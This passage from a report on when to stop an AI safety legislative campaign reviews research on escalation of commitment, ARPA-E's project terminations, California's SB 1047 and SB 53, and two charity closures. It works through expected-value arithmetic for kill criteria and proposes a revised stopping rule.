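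The milestone for the hearing is due on May 31, 2027, when the session will already be over. The tripwire is set for six weeks earlier, so that the board can meet while the campaign still has time to look for another committee, though the board may not act even then.

The second cause comes from the advice in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025) to "insist that the bills you endorse have co-sponsors from both parties". Klein's fifth step is to fix the plan, so the director should start approaching legislators from the other party in January 2027 rather than just wait for the tripwire. The tripwire is there in case they all refuse.

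Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* tells teams to discard any scenario they can't control, which would rule out action by Congress. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent problems, but a tripwire is also useful for problems the team can't prevent. The nonprofit can't stop Congress, but it can decide whether to keep spending on a state law that might soon have no effect. At the end of June 2027, it would still have $1.2 million of the foundation's money to save or redirect.

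A warning sign for the coalition is harder to find, because a change of mood has no clear date. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, an organizer for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, says the risk of becoming "an anti-AI vehicle" is real. The organizer estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances around AI. An outsider can look for such a change by comparing the coalition's public letters with the bill, though this could miss supporters who put off legislators in meetings.

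The last cause can only partly become a tripwire. An amendment that protects developers from lawsuits would be public and would come before the governor signs the bill, so the board could still withdraw its support. But if the bill passes as the nonprofit wrote it, developers might publish vague frameworks and legislators might decide that they have dealt with AI. That damage would appear only after June 2029, when the campaign has met its success criterion and its staff may have left. It would also be hard to recognize, because the absence of a stricter bill in 2030 could mean either that legislators have become complacent or that the law is working.

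The board can't write a tripwire for that, but it can change the plan. It could set aside $20,000 now for an outside reader to examine the first frameworks in 2030, using questions the board writes before the campaign begins. One question might be whether each framework names a test result that would make the developer hold back a model. The answers would come too late to stop the campaign, but the foundation could use them to decide whether to fund a campaign for the same law in another state.

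## Do stopping rules written in advance make people stop?

The campaign now has a kill criterion and five tripwires, but nothing forces the board to obey them. Researchers have tested whether people follow such rules, mostly by asking managers or business students what to do about a failing investment, and the results conflict. In two experiments from the 1990s, some kinds of rule made people less willing to continue. In a 2021 experiment, a rule made people more likely to continue when results fell just short of the threshold it set.

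### Rules that helped and rules that did little

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared six ways of getting people to cut their losses. Participants learned that an investment was going badly and then decided how much more to commit. Three methods worked best: having people set minimum targets and accept that missing them would lead to a change in policy, making failure less threatening, and telling people that their bosses would judge how they made the decision, not how it turned out. Telling people that they would answer for the results of their first investment made them commit more. Having them write out the pros and cons of each option did not seem to help.

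*Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment* (Pala, Vriens and Vennix) quotes the instructions from that experiment, which show that participants wrote the minimum targets themselves. A "change in policy" could also mean something short of stopping, so in this report's terms the targets were closer to tripwires than to kill criteria.

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested senior executives, who had to decide whether to abandon a new product that was failing. The executives showed a strong bias toward continuing, so the researchers tried five remedies:

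- stressing uncertainty and possible bad outcomes
- stressing what else the money could do
- having executives commit at launch to a stopping rule they wrote themselves
- having them commit at launch to a stopping rule that was already fixed
- giving the later decision to somebody new

Neither better information nor rules that the executives wrote themselves did much to reduce the bias. The new decision-maker worked best, slightly ahead of the fixed rule. None of the five remedies removed the bias completely. According to Pala and colleagues, the researchers concluded that managers distort information to justify what they have already done, so the best remedies leave less to interpretation.

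Some information may help. Pala and colleagues ran an experiment with undergraduates who had backed a supermarket's discount strategy and then learned that it was failing. Students who received no help invested another €624,000 on average, out of a possible €1 million. Those who received a diagram showing how the causes of the company's results affected one another invested €433,000. Those who received a plain list of the same factors invested €489,000, which was not significantly different from the diagram group. A theory of change is a similar diagram, so the board might benefit from rereading its own before deciding, although the students with the diagram still invested a lot in a failing strategy.

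The bias toward continuing also varies. *Escalation Bias* found little sign of it in seven comparisons with 365 people making decisions about advertising and product design. In *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, managers received market share and profit targets at the start, then saw a hypothetical product fall further and further below these targets. Everyone saw the same figures, but managers were more reluctant to stop a highly innovative product than a minor variation on an old one. If the same is true of politics, a campaign for the first law of its kind may be harder to stop than a campaign to renew an existing law.

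### When a rule made people continue

Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave 128 MBA students a case about a company that makes emission valves for cars. They were 28 years old on average and had more than eight years of work experience. Some played the product manager and decided whether to launch a new valve. Liang dropped the five who decided against it. The others learned that somebody else had launched it. The company had expected the valve to win about 40 percent of the market in its first year. It won 25.25 percent that year and 23.75 percent in the second.

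The students then chose between staying in the market and cashing out. Cashing out was worth $669,466, much more than the $257,183 expected value of staying. Liang had told about half of the students that the valve's market share must be at least 25 percent. Its share was 23.75 percent, which meant cashing out under that rule.

Liang repeated the experiment with 129 students, this time telling them explicitly that the company should end the project if the market share was below 10 percent. The share fell from 11 to 9.5 percent.

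| Share who chose to continue | With a rule | Without a rule |
|---|---|---|
| **First study, everyone** | 72.6% | 50.8% |
| Had launched the product | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Had not launched it | 68.8% | 35.5% |
| **Second study, everyone** | 60% | 42.9% |
| Had launched the product | 65% | 60% |
| Had not launched it | 56% | 25% |

In both studies, most of the students who had a rule broke it, and students with a rule were more likely to continue than students without one. Nearly all of the effect came from people who had not launched the product. Without a rule, they were much more willing to stop than people who had launched it, but with a rule, most of that difference disappeared. The rule made no significant difference to people who had launched the product, though the first study had only 30 people in each of those groups and could easily have missed a real effect.

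The second study is weaker evidence. Its overall difference was only marginally significant, and its percentages and test statistics fit a sample of 94 people, while its description of the participants implies 121.

Liang's explanation is that a stopping rule becomes a goal in itself. People work harder as they get close to a goal, just as rats in a 1930s experiment ran faster as they approached food. A product 1.25 points below the threshold looks nearly safe, so people concentrate on getting it past the threshold instead of asking whether it will ever reach 40 percent. The ratings support part of this explanation, since students with a rule rated the same results as less bad and the objective as more attainable.

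The experiment doesn't show that the closeness of the results to the threshold was responsible, though. Everyone who had a rule saw results just below it, so nobody knows what they would have done at 15 percent. The rule may have given them a lower number to compare with, since a share of 23.75 percent looks much worse beside a forecast of 40 percent than beside a minimum of 25. They may also have inferred from the rule that the company would have been content with 25 percent.

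Something similar happens with limits people set for themselves. BYU News describes an experiment in which shoppers chose between a better television priced $18 above a target and a worse one priced $18 below it. About 55 percent of those who had first named the most they would pay bought the more expensive set, compared with 31 percent of those who had not. Buying a television is very different from closing a project, but in both cases people who had a limit were more willing to go slightly past it.

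### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Who set the rule | What a miss was supposed to lead to | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simonson and Staw | The people deciding | A change in policy | People committed less |
| Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, self-set rule | The executives deciding | Stopping | Little change |
| Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, fixed rule | Somebody else | Stopping | People were less committed to continuing |
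| Liang | The company in the case | Stopping | More people continued |

Who sets the rule can't fully explain these differing results. Self-set targets worked in Simonson and Staw's study but not with the executives, and a rule set by somebody else worked with the executives but backfired with Liang's students. Who sets it may still matter, because people who write their own rule can make it easy to pass and probably feel more entitled to reinterpret it.

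The experiments may conflict partly because they measured success differently. Simonson and Staw measured how much people committed, so cutting a budget by a third counted as an improvement. In Liang's experiment people could only continue or stop. A minimum target might well lead people to spend less but not to quit.

The effect of a stopping rule probably also depends on how close the results are to the threshold. Liang says earlier researchers ignored the possibility that a rule could encourage people to continue when they had only just missed the threshold. A rule could therefore help when results are far below the threshold and do harm when they are slightly below it. This would explain why the studies disagree, but somebody would have to test the same rule at several distances from the threshold to confirm it.

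The last difference is whether people had committed to the rule. The executives committed to theirs when they launched the product. Liang only told students that the rule existed, and those who took over somebody else's product had never agreed to it. The rule backfired most clearly in that group. Even the executives could break their commitment, because an experiment on whether people choose to stop has to leave them the choice. These studies therefore show how people treat a rule they can ignore, and provide little evidence about a rule that cuts off funding by default.

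Writing down a threshold probably isn't enough to make people stop. The evidence is better for a threshold that someone else sets and the people running the project accept in advance, though even that leaves some of the bias in place.

### Who should decide

Bringing in a new decision-maker might help, because somebody who did not start a project has no need to defend it. The executives' experiment supports this, and so does the gap among Liang's students who had no rule. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested the idea with 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm. The company in the scenario had authorized $100,000 to win a $1 million sale and had spent $60,000 of it when the customer seemed likely to choose a competitor. Participants could keep the remaining $40,000 or risk it on a 20 percent chance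 of earning back the whole $100,000. The expected return on the $40,000 was therefore $20,000.

Half the participants were told to imagine that they had authorized the spending, and the other half that a predecessor had. Barton and colleagues found support, under some conditions, for handing the decision to somebody new. They found none for reassuring people that the original decision had been reasonable, which casts some doubt on Simonson and Staw's finding that making failure less threatening helps.

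Handing the decision to a newcomer may not prevent escalation if the newcomer is also optimistic about the project. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, tested whether escalation comes from having made the first decision or from having believed at the start that the product would do well. They found that the early belief was the main cause. People who held it gave too little weight to bad news even if they had not made the original decision. If the same is true of advocacy, the campaign would gain little by handing its decision to the director of another AI safety group, who had no part in launching it but probably has the same hopes for it.

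There is even a case for keeping the original decision-maker. Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, presented the first decision as a real option, a limited investment that buys the right, but not the obligation, to invest more later. People who saw it this way treated later bad news as worse and more important, and they were less likely to continue than a new decision-maker. A foundation could copy this by describing its first grant as a way to find out whether a second one makes sense. This would take little effort to try, though the idea resembles a system that companies have used for decades with mixed results.

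### Stage gates at Sony Ericsson

In a stage-gate process, a company divides a project into stages and reviews it at a "gate" after each one. Managers compare the project with its business case and decide whether to pay for the next stage. This is meant to keep early commitments small and end weak projects before they become expensive. In *Stage-Gate Escalation*, Klingebiel and Esser (2020) studied how weak projects still got through the gates at the former phone maker Sony Ericsson, and found the same patterns at a second company.

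Early in development, too much was uncertain to show that a business case was wrong. Later, when people had better information, they were concentrating on finishing the product and were less interested in updating the case. When somebody did revise a business case downward, this drew extra attention from the rest of the organization, which seemed to make closure less likely.

The same could happen to a campaign. In March 2027 nobody can prove that the committee chair will refuse a hearing. By April 2028 the staff may know a lot about the chair, but they are busy counting votes, and nobody has time to reconsider whether the campaign makes sense. The finding about attention is the most worrying for this campaign, because its tripwires are designed to attract attention. If nine worried people meet because a hearing was missed, they may well plan how to rescue the campaign rather than end it.

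Evidence from two companies that make products isn't enough to establish how a nonprofit board will behave. The finding about attention is also only an association, and managers may have paid more attention to projects they already had good reason to save. Still, the finding is a reason to decide, before calling a tripwire meeting, which conclusions it may reach.

Field evidence on kill criteria is scarce, partly because few teams seem to use them. Liang cites a 2014 study in which no high-technology product team reported using a stopping rule to prevent escalation.

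### How ARPA-E stops projects

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy, or ARPA-E, is a US agency that funds risky energy research. Its staff manage projects much more closely than most research funders do. Each project has a program director, who serves a renewable three-year term. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), program directors must by law recommend ending projects that fall short of expectations. The head of the agency makes the final decision.

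According to the assessment's chapter on *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, the program director rates each project green, yellow or red every quarter. Green means the project is meeting its milestones, yellow that it has missed some but can recover, and red that it has missed important ones and may not recover. Across all projects and quarters, 55 percent of ratings were green, 38 percent yellow and 7 percent red.

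A red rating does not end an ARPA-E project, so the agency's milestones are tripwires in the terms used here. About a third of red ratings improved in the next quarter, and some projects with several consecutive red quarters recovered and ran to their planned end. The National Academies suggest these recoveries as a reason not to stop every project that has two red quarters in a row, since the cause might be temporary, such as the lead researcher's illness.

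The ratings are less objective than they look, because the program director can also change the milestones. At least 45 percent of projects had at least one milestone added or removed. When a team misses a milestone, the director may lower the target, move the date or drop it. Some projects may have gone from red to yellow because the director changed their milestones, and the available data can't show how many.

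ARPA-E rarely ended projects early. It stopped 25 of the 440 in the analysis, or about 6 percent. (The chapter elsewhere counts only 234 completed projects, which would make it 11 percent.) Of those 25, 22 were red at the end. Projects at another US research funder, the Advanced Technology Program, ended early at a similar rate, but mostly for different reasons. Of the 768 awards it made between 1990 and September 2004, 77 ended early. Only 14 percent of those, or about 11 projects, ended for lack of technical progress, while more than half ended because of changes in the companies or their markets. When a program has such a low rate, most of its weak projects probably run to their planned end, though this doesn't prove that the funder is too lenient, since it may have chosen its projects well.

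Program directors can also shrink a project instead of stopping it. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, used the agency's internal data to examine how staff abandoned, shrank or expanded projects. Staff made changes often, especially to timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than other projects that ended up the same size. This is consistent with staff cutting the weaker projects, but nobody can observe what those projects would have produced without the cuts. The average project, however, gained half a year and $200,000, according to the National Academies.

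These two accounts overlap, because much of the National Academies chapter draws on Goldstein and Kearney's analysis. A later paper, Goldstein and Kearney's *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2024), discloses that Kearney invests with a firm that supports some ARPA-E-funded companies. Grist reports that a later National Academies review found ARPA-E's projects much more likely to win patents and further investment than projects the agency had rejected. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stopping projects.

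ARPA-E also offers a rough test of whether new decision-makers are more willing to stop projects. Because program directors leave after a few years, 70 percent of projects had at least one change of director. If new directors were much more willing to stop, those projects should have ended early more often, but the analysis found no relationship. The test is weak because only 25 projects ended early, and a project that ends early has less time to change directors. A new director also takes over from a colleague and may share that colleague's hopes for the project. Even so, bringing in a new decision-maker may help less in an agency than in an experiment.

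### What carries over to an advocacy group

Liang's students knew what cashing out was worth, but the campaign's board will never have a figure like $669,466 to compare with the value of another session, or a measure like market share. In a simulated marketing task, Bragger, Hantula and Kirnan (1998) found that people whose results varied more stayed longer in a losing venture and put more money into it. People who could not buy extra information also stayed longer. Political feedback varies a great deal, which is another reason to rely on recorded votes. It may also be worth setting aside money to find out more before the board decides, for example by paying for a few days of a former committee aide's time.

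Another difference is that the nonprofit has only one project. When ARPA-E closes a project, the program director still has others to run and can recommend new ones. If the nonprofit closes its campaign, four people lose their jobs and the board has nothing left to govern. Liang recommends showing decision-makers the other projects they could support, but this board doesn't have any. The foundation does, much like ARPA-E, so it is better placed to ask whether another year of this campaign is worth more than something else.

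Real advocates probably face more pressure to continue than the participants in these experiments did. Liang's task took about half an hour, and nobody's salary depended on the answer. A director who has spent seventeen months promising legislators that the campaign will last has much stronger reasons to continue.

The foundation could reduce some of that pressure by agreeing to pay severance and promising not to penalize staff for a timely stop when they next apply for money. Biyalogorsky and colleagues mention a former head of Eastman Kodak who counted a new product team as a success when it rightly decided to give up, and called its project "the world's fastest failure". The evidence on whether making failure less threatening helps is mixed, as Barton and colleagues' result shows. But severance for four people costs much less than another year of a campaign that should have ended.

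### Rewriting the campaign's kill criterion

The original criterion leaves the decision to the board chair, who voted to start the campaign and presumably believes in it. The board chose the threshold of two committees itself, and the evidence for rules people set for themselves is weak. The criterion also has no plan for a near miss, the situation in which Liang's students went wrong.

Because the criterion depends on recorded votes, the nonprofit could pay a retired legislative clerk a small fee to read the public record and report whether the condition has been met. The clerk doesn't need an opinion about AI, and it may be better not to have one. A tripwire requires judgment, so the board can't leave it to a clerk, but it can ask someone who had no part in launching the campaign to chair the meeting. Before the discussion starts, each member could write down whether they would start this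 campaign today. That might keep the first person with a rescue plan from persuading everyone else, although nobody seems to have tested it.

The threshold should come from the foundation, or better, from somebody it hires who knows the legislature. That person could look at how far earlier bills had got by the same point and propose a number before seeing the director's. The director should be able to object before the 2027 session opens, because a threshold that the staff think is absurd will not bind them for long. (How demanding it should be depends on the costs of stopping too early and too late.)

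The criterion should include a sentence on near misses, which are worth less in this legislature than they look. If one committee has approved the bill by May 2028, the campaign may seem one vote short, but the bill has to start again in January. Suppose the staff then think there is a 30 percent chance that both committees approve it in 2029. With their earlier estimates of 60 percent for the floor votes and 75 percent for the governor's signature, the chance of a law is about 14 percent (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.75). Anyone who argues for continuing should have to base the argument on that chance rather than on how close the campaign came to the threshold.

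Finally, the money should stop unless the condition is met. Under the original wording, the nonprofit offers to return what it hasn't spent, so closing requires the board to act against its own staff. It would be safer for the foundation to hold the money. Between the start of June 2028 and the end of June 2029 it is due to pay $650,000, and shutting down over 60 days would cost about $100,000 of that. A revised criterion might read:

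> The foundation will pay for work after May 31, 2028 only if two legislative committees, including the technology committee, have voted to approve the bill by that date. One approval is not enough, even if a second vote was close or a chair has promised one. A committee that sends the bill forward without a recommendation has not approved it. A retired legislative clerk who has never worked for the nonprofit or the foundation will check the public record and report to both by June 7, 2028. If the condition has not been met, the foundation will pay only for a 60-day shutdown.

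The foundation could still keep funding a campaign that missed its target, because its program officer may also want the campaign to succeed, and even a fixed rule did not fully remove the executives' bias toward continuing. But the foundation would have to approve new spending after an outsider had reported the miss, and the people who sign off on that spending could ask why the campaign should continue.

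## Stopping too early and stopping too late

The revised kill criterion makes the campaign easier to stop, which is an improvement only if the campaign stops at the right time. A kill criterion can end a project that should continue (a false stop) or prolong one that should end (a false continuation). Whether a project should continue depends on what else its money and people could do, so it may be right to end a fairly good campaign if something better needs the funding.

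### What each mistake costs

Leaving aside the staff's estimates, suppose there are only two kinds of campaign. A strong one has a 20 percent chance of passing its bill in any session, and a weak one has a 4 percent chance. Another year of either costs $600,000. Suppose also that the foundation values the law at $6 million, meaning it thinks $6 million spent elsewhere could do as much good.

A year of a strong campaign is then worth $1.2 million on average (20 percent of $6 million), which is $600,000 more than it costs. A year of a weak one is worth $240,000, or $360,000 less than it costs. A board that doesn't know which kind it has should continue if the campaign has more than a 37.5 percent chance of being strong. At 37.5 percent, the expected loss from stopping a strong campaign equals the expected loss from continuing a weak one (0.375 × $600,000 = 0.625 × $360,000).

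This break-even point depends on the value of the law. If the foundation values the law at $12 million, the board should continue unless it is about 94 percent sure that the campaign is weak. If the foundation values it at $4 million, the board should stop unless it is at least 69 percent sure that the campaign is strong. People may disagree about when to quit because they value the law differently.

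A false stop is harder to undo than a false continuation. A strong campaign needs five sessions on average to win, so it spends $3 million to get a law worth $6 million, and closing it permanently loses the $3 million difference. Its four staff also find other jobs, and a new team would have to win the trust of the committee's aides again. A board can end a false continuation at any time, but it may keep failing to do so. A weak campaign that ran until it won would take 25 sessions and cost $15 million on average, and its staff could have spent those years on something better.

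Both mistakes are hard to see afterwards. If a campaign closes too early, nobody sees the law it would have won. A weak campaign that carries on still produces briefings and annual reports, which can look like progress.

### Why a lost session is weak evidence

A strong campaign loses three sessions in a row 51 percent of the time (0.8<sup>3</sup>), and a weak one 88 percent of the time (0.96<sup>3</sup>). If half of 100 campaigns are strong, about 26 strong campaigns and 44 weak ones will still have no law after three sessions. A board whose campaign has lost three sessions should therefore lower its estimate of the chance that the campaign is strong only from 50 percent to about 37 percent. By then it has spent $1.8 million and is almost exactly at the break-even point.

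Losing is weak evidence against a campaign because strong campaigns usually lose too. Even if weak campaigns had only a 0.1 percent chance of winning each session, three losses would lower the board's belief that its campaign is strong only to 34 percent.

Whether a campaign gets a committee hearing is much more informative. Suppose strong campaigns get one in their first session 80 percent of the time and weak ones 30 percent of the time. Ten of the 50 strong campaigns and 35 of the 50 weak ones would then go without a hearing, so a campaign that doesn't get one has a 10 in 45, or about 22 percent, chance of being strong. The board would know this by the end of May 2027, after spending $250,000. The board would need seven lost sessions to learn as much from losses alone.

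A board can have good reason to become more confident in its campaign even after its bill fails. If no bill passes without a hearing, 30 of the strong campaigns and 13 of the weak ones get a hearing in the first session but no law. A board in that group should raise its estimated chance that the campaign is strong from 50 percent to about 70 percent.

These results change with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Chance the campaign is strong after three lost sessions | After one missed hearing |
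|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 22% |
| The board starts out 80% sure that it is strong | 70% | 53% |
| The board starts out 20% sure | 13% | 7% |
| Strong campaigns pass their bill 50% of the time per session | 12% | 22% |
| Hearings are a courtesy: strong campaigns get one 60% of the time, weak ones 50% | 37% | 44% |

Losing is good evidence that a campaign is weak only where strong campaigns usually win quickly, which is rare in politics, and failing to get a hearing is good evidence only where weak campaigns seldom get one. Before choosing a criterion, the board should ask how often a good campaign would fail it and how often a bad one would pass. A former committee aide could probably give rough answers to both questions.

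### How strict the campaign's rule should be

A stricter rule catches more weak campaigns but also ends more strong ones. With the original numbers, three possible rules compare as follows.

| The campaign ends if there is | Strong campaigns it ends | Weak campaigns it ends |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing in the first session | 20% | 70% |
| No hearing in either of the first two sessions | 4% | 49% |
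| No law after three sessions | 51% | 88% |

Waiting for a second session cuts false stops from 20 percent to 4 percent, but it costs another $600,000 and lets half of the weak campaigns through. The 4 percent estimate is too low because it is calculated as if the two sessions were independent, when the same chair may refuse both times for the same reason.

The arithmetic supports the board's choice to make a missed hearing a tripwire. At 22 percent, the campaign is below the break-even point, so the board should stop unless it can cheaply learn more. Another two weeks would cost about $23,000 and might let the director find out whether the chair rejected the bill or just ran out of time.

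The kill criterion is harder to defend. The staff gave the bill a 36 percent chance of winning two committee approvals by May 2028, so the criterion will probably end the campaign, and in some cases that would be a mistake. If only one committee has approved the bill by then, the staff put the chance of a law in 2029 at about 14 percent. That chance is worth about $810,000 if the law is worth $6 million, and continuing would cost only $550,000 more than an orderly shutdown. On those numbers, ending the campaign because "one approval is not enough" would be a false stop.

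That conclusion depends on the staff's guess that both committees would have a 30 percent chance of approving the bill in 2029. If the real chance is below about 20 percent, stopping is better. The staff have a stake in the answer, so the outside adviser who proposes the threshold should also supply this estimate. If the adviser's figure is well above 20 percent, the technology committee's approval alone should be enough to meet the criterion.

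### A strict rule in California

On September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, another AI safety bill by Senator Wiener. If the sponsors of SB 1047 had promised to stop unless a bill was signed by the end of September 2024, they would have quit a year before SB 53 was signed.

A rule based on earlier steps would probably have kept SB 1047's supporters going, because the bill had passed both chambers. A bill that gets that far in California usually becomes law. KTVU's *Gov. Newsom vetoed these California bills* cites a count by the news site CalMatters in which Newsom vetoed 18 percent of the bills that reached him that year. The rate is presumably higher for controversial bills, but SB 1047 still failed only at the last of many steps.

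There were other hopeful signs on the day of the veto. Newsom objected to the bill's design in his veto message, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), and announced the same day that he had enlisted experts to help the state. The California Chamber of Commerce, which welcomed the veto, expected more work on AI standards in 2025 (CalChamber, 2024). Wiener said in a joint release by Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action that he planned to work with the governor's group the following year.

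These signs look clearer now than they did then. Politicians often soften a veto with kind words, and they can appoint experts to avoid acting on a subject. It would not have been foolish to predict in October 2024 that nothing would come of it.

The SB 1047 case shows that a strict deadline can cause a false stop, but not how often this happens. People remember the bill partly because its author came back and got a law passed. A campaign that returns every year without success is much less likely to be used as an example. Judging the rule fairly would require listing all the comparable bills that failed, finding out which backers carried on, and counting how many of them ever got a law passed.

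It is also debatable whether SB 53 was the law the sponsors had wanted. The earlier bill, SB 1047, went beyond safety testing. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), the bill would have required safeguards from the companies that supply developers' computing power and created a state board to oversee the largest models. Developers would also have needed the ability to turn off the models they controlled. SB 53 mainly requires transparency. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), its main provisions require large developers to publish a safety framework, let companies and the public report safety incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek penalties from companies that don't comply.

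SB 53 would not meet a success criterion that required safety testing or a shutdown ability, but it would count as a success for the hypothetical nonprofit, which wants published frameworks and fines. So whether quitting in 2024 would have been too early depends partly on which criteria the sponsors had written down.

The case also does not show that the sponsors' persistence produced the law. The governor's office, which has an interest in crediting him, says that SB 53 builds on a report by experts he had convened. Still, the experts could have written that report even if every sponsor had given up, and another legislator might have carried a bill based on it. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes a "tumultuous year of negotiations" before the signing, so someone had to keep negotiating. But if one group had left, only its own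 contribution would have been lost.

### An aid charity that closed after 18 months

The Center for Effective Aid Policy tried to persuade rich countries to spend their development aid more cost-effectively. Like the hypothetical nonprofit, it was a small group trying to influence governments. It came out of a program run by AIM, a charity incubator that trains founders and gives them seed money, with $160,000 in October 2022. (An AIM page, Charity Entrepreneurship's *Center for Effective Aid Policy*, gives $170,000.)

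In its launch plan, published that December, the Center for Effective Aid Policy named three areas of work for its first year: promoting the comparison of aid projects with simple cash transfers, resisting aid cuts, and bringing talented people into the field. The plan included no success criteria, no conditions for stopping and no review date. The founders did acknowledge what would be lost by continuing a project that should stop, writing that their funding would otherwise most likely have gone to highly effective charities.

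Mathias Bonde, one of the two founders of the Center for Effective Aid Policy, published a post-mortem of the organization. An early campaign against aid cuts in Sweden failed. After a little over a year, two Dutch parties included a larger share of aid for the poorest countries in their election programs. The center also got meetings with senior decision-makers, but the plans they made together repeatedly failed. After several such failures, Bonde concluded that bad luck was not the only cause. The center closed in May 2024.

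That was better evidence than a lost vote, because the center had reached the people it needed to persuade and learned why they wouldn't act. Some doubted its approach. Others agreed with it, but most of their budgets were already committed, and hundreds of other organizations were competing for the rest.

But Bonde also blames the founders. Neither had worked in development, their briefings were not good enough, and their motivation fell. One left after becoming a parent. An adviser on the Dutch work thought it could have succeeded with more time and better execution, and Bonde accepts that five to eight years of effort might have changed things. This team may therefore have been right to close even if the idea deserved a longer attempt.

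The post-mortem mentions no criterion or review date set in advance, although the founders may have agreed on something privately. Bonde admits that losing conviction did not necessarily mean any facts had changed, since they had known from the start that the odds were poor. A criterion written in 2022 could have helped distinguish lost conviction from a change in the facts. If the founders had predicted, say, that one ministry would agree to a pilot by the end of 2023, Bonde could have compared the result with what they expected when they were still optimistic.

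### Do effective altruists quit too early?

Some readers thought the closure showed a wider problem. In September 2024 an anonymous author posted *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations* on a forum for effective altruists, describing it as tentative. The argument has four premises:

1. Effective altruists have learned to admire people who quit when a project doesn't deliver results in the short term. The post announcing the aid center's closure received 538 points from readers' votes.
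2. Projects with a high expected value often look like failures early on. One with a 20 percent chance of success can be worth pursuing if success would be transformative.
3. In fields such as aid policy and AI safety, people need years to build the expertise and relationships that produce results.
4. The aid center was building both, but closed, apparently because it lacked short-term success.

The author concludes that the community may now be mistaking early setbacks for reasons to quit, and may be losing rare but important successes.

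The second and third premises are sound, and the calculation about lost sessions supports them. But they don't establish the conclusion. Bad projects also look like failures early on, so the premises show only that early results are weak evidence, not that the evidence favors continuing.

The second premise also depends on the 20 percent being accurate. *What I didn’t expect about being a funder* describes a "1% fallacy", in which grant applicants argue that even a 1 or 10 percent chance of a huge benefit is worth funding, when the true chance of changing a national law may be closer to 0.1 or 0.01 percent. Bonde thinks the aid center made this mistake.

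The first premise is about praise for closures, which people may give because closures are rare. The same grantmaker calls it exceptionally rare for a nonprofit to close because its work isn't effective enough, since a group can continue as long as it can persuade donors to fund it. The experiments on escalation also suggest that people tend to continue too long. The fourth premise leaves out most of Bonde's reasons, including the meetings that produced no results.

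Joey, of AIM, replied that even the charities AIM incubates too often keep going when they perform badly. Joey would judge a project by whether it is a better bet than other uses of its money and people, rather than by whether it could still work. For a group of six charities two years after they began, Joey expected that closing the bottom two and moving their staff and funding to the top two would do far more good. That would be a closure rate of about 33 percent, roughly double AIM's rate at the time.

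AIM helped to start both of the charities whose closures prompted the discussion, so Joey knows such groups well but also has an interest in defending AIM's record. The proposal assumes that somebody can pick out the bottom two after two years. That may be possible for a health charity with a pilot study, but it would be much harder for six campaigns that each want a law. With the earlier numbers, a campaign that has lost two sessions still has a 41 percent chance of being strong, so a funder that closed campaigns for having no law by then would be wrong about two times in five. If it closed those that missed a first-year hearing, it would be wrong a little more than one time in five.

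The proposal also assumes that the staff and money would do more good elsewhere. Joey guessed that about 75 percent of founders who close a charity go on to work that most people would consider very high impact. The anonymous author replied that such jobs attract strong applicants anyway, so moving people into them may achieve less than moving money.

This led the author to the better point that founders and funders can disagree about closing a project even when both are right. A funder compares the project with the best other use of its money, while a founder compares it with their own next-best job and can also look for a different donor. Another commenter pointed out that a weaker project may be worth continuing if the new donor's money would not otherwise have gone to anything as good.

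In the campaign example, the foundation should stop funding a weak campaign, because $600,000 buys only $240,000 worth of good by the foundation's standards. But if a local donor offers to take over, and would otherwise spend the money on something the foundation considers worth $100,000, continuing the campaign is the better use of the donor's money, provided its four staff wouldn't do much more good elsewhere. Such rescues are probably uncommon. The commenter noted that large outside funders often want three or four years of operation first, and Joey thought that outside money tends to go to charities that were already doing well.

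A kill criterion should therefore specify whether it ends the campaign or only one funder's support. The revised version defines what the foundation will pay for and leaves the nonprofit free to look for money elsewhere.

### A charity that set a threshold and then rejected it

The Maternal Health Initiative came out of the same incubation program in 2022, with a seed grant of $220,000, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Maternal Health Initiative*. It trained nurses and midwives in Ghana to advise women about contraception after childbirth. Unlike the aid center, it had both a review point and a threshold.

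The founders began to have doubts within months. In the interview *Sarah Eustis-Guthrie on why she shut down her charity* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Eustis-Guthrie, one of the two founders, recalled that family planning already seemed easy to get in Ghana's capital. The founders decided that only running a program could settle their doubts, and agreed to revisit the question in a year.

Eustis-Guthrie now recommends such "reevaluation points" to everyone. They guarantee that a team will reconsider its plan, and they let people put their worries aside until then. The founders agreed on a date but did not state what result would make them stop.

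In *Why We Shut Down*, Eustis-Guthrie and Williamson write that their threshold for the pilot study in late 2023 was a 10-percentage-point rise in contraceptive use. They expected a rise of that size to cost about $105 per year of healthy life gained, which would have made the program competitive with the best global health charities.

Whether the pilot met that threshold depends on which survey counts. According to the Maternal Health Initiative's closure announcement, contraceptive use among women at postnatal appointments rose from 2 to 5 percent when the team asked immediately. In a phone survey two weeks later, it rose from 0 to 22 percent, but that survey compared only 50 women with 41. At child welfare clinics, it didn't rise in either survey. The founders distrusted the phone results, but thought the postnatal program might have come close to a 10-point increase or exceeded it. A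 team that wanted to continue could have cited the phone survey and declared success. The founders could have prevented this by writing down beforehand which survey would count and how many women it had to include.

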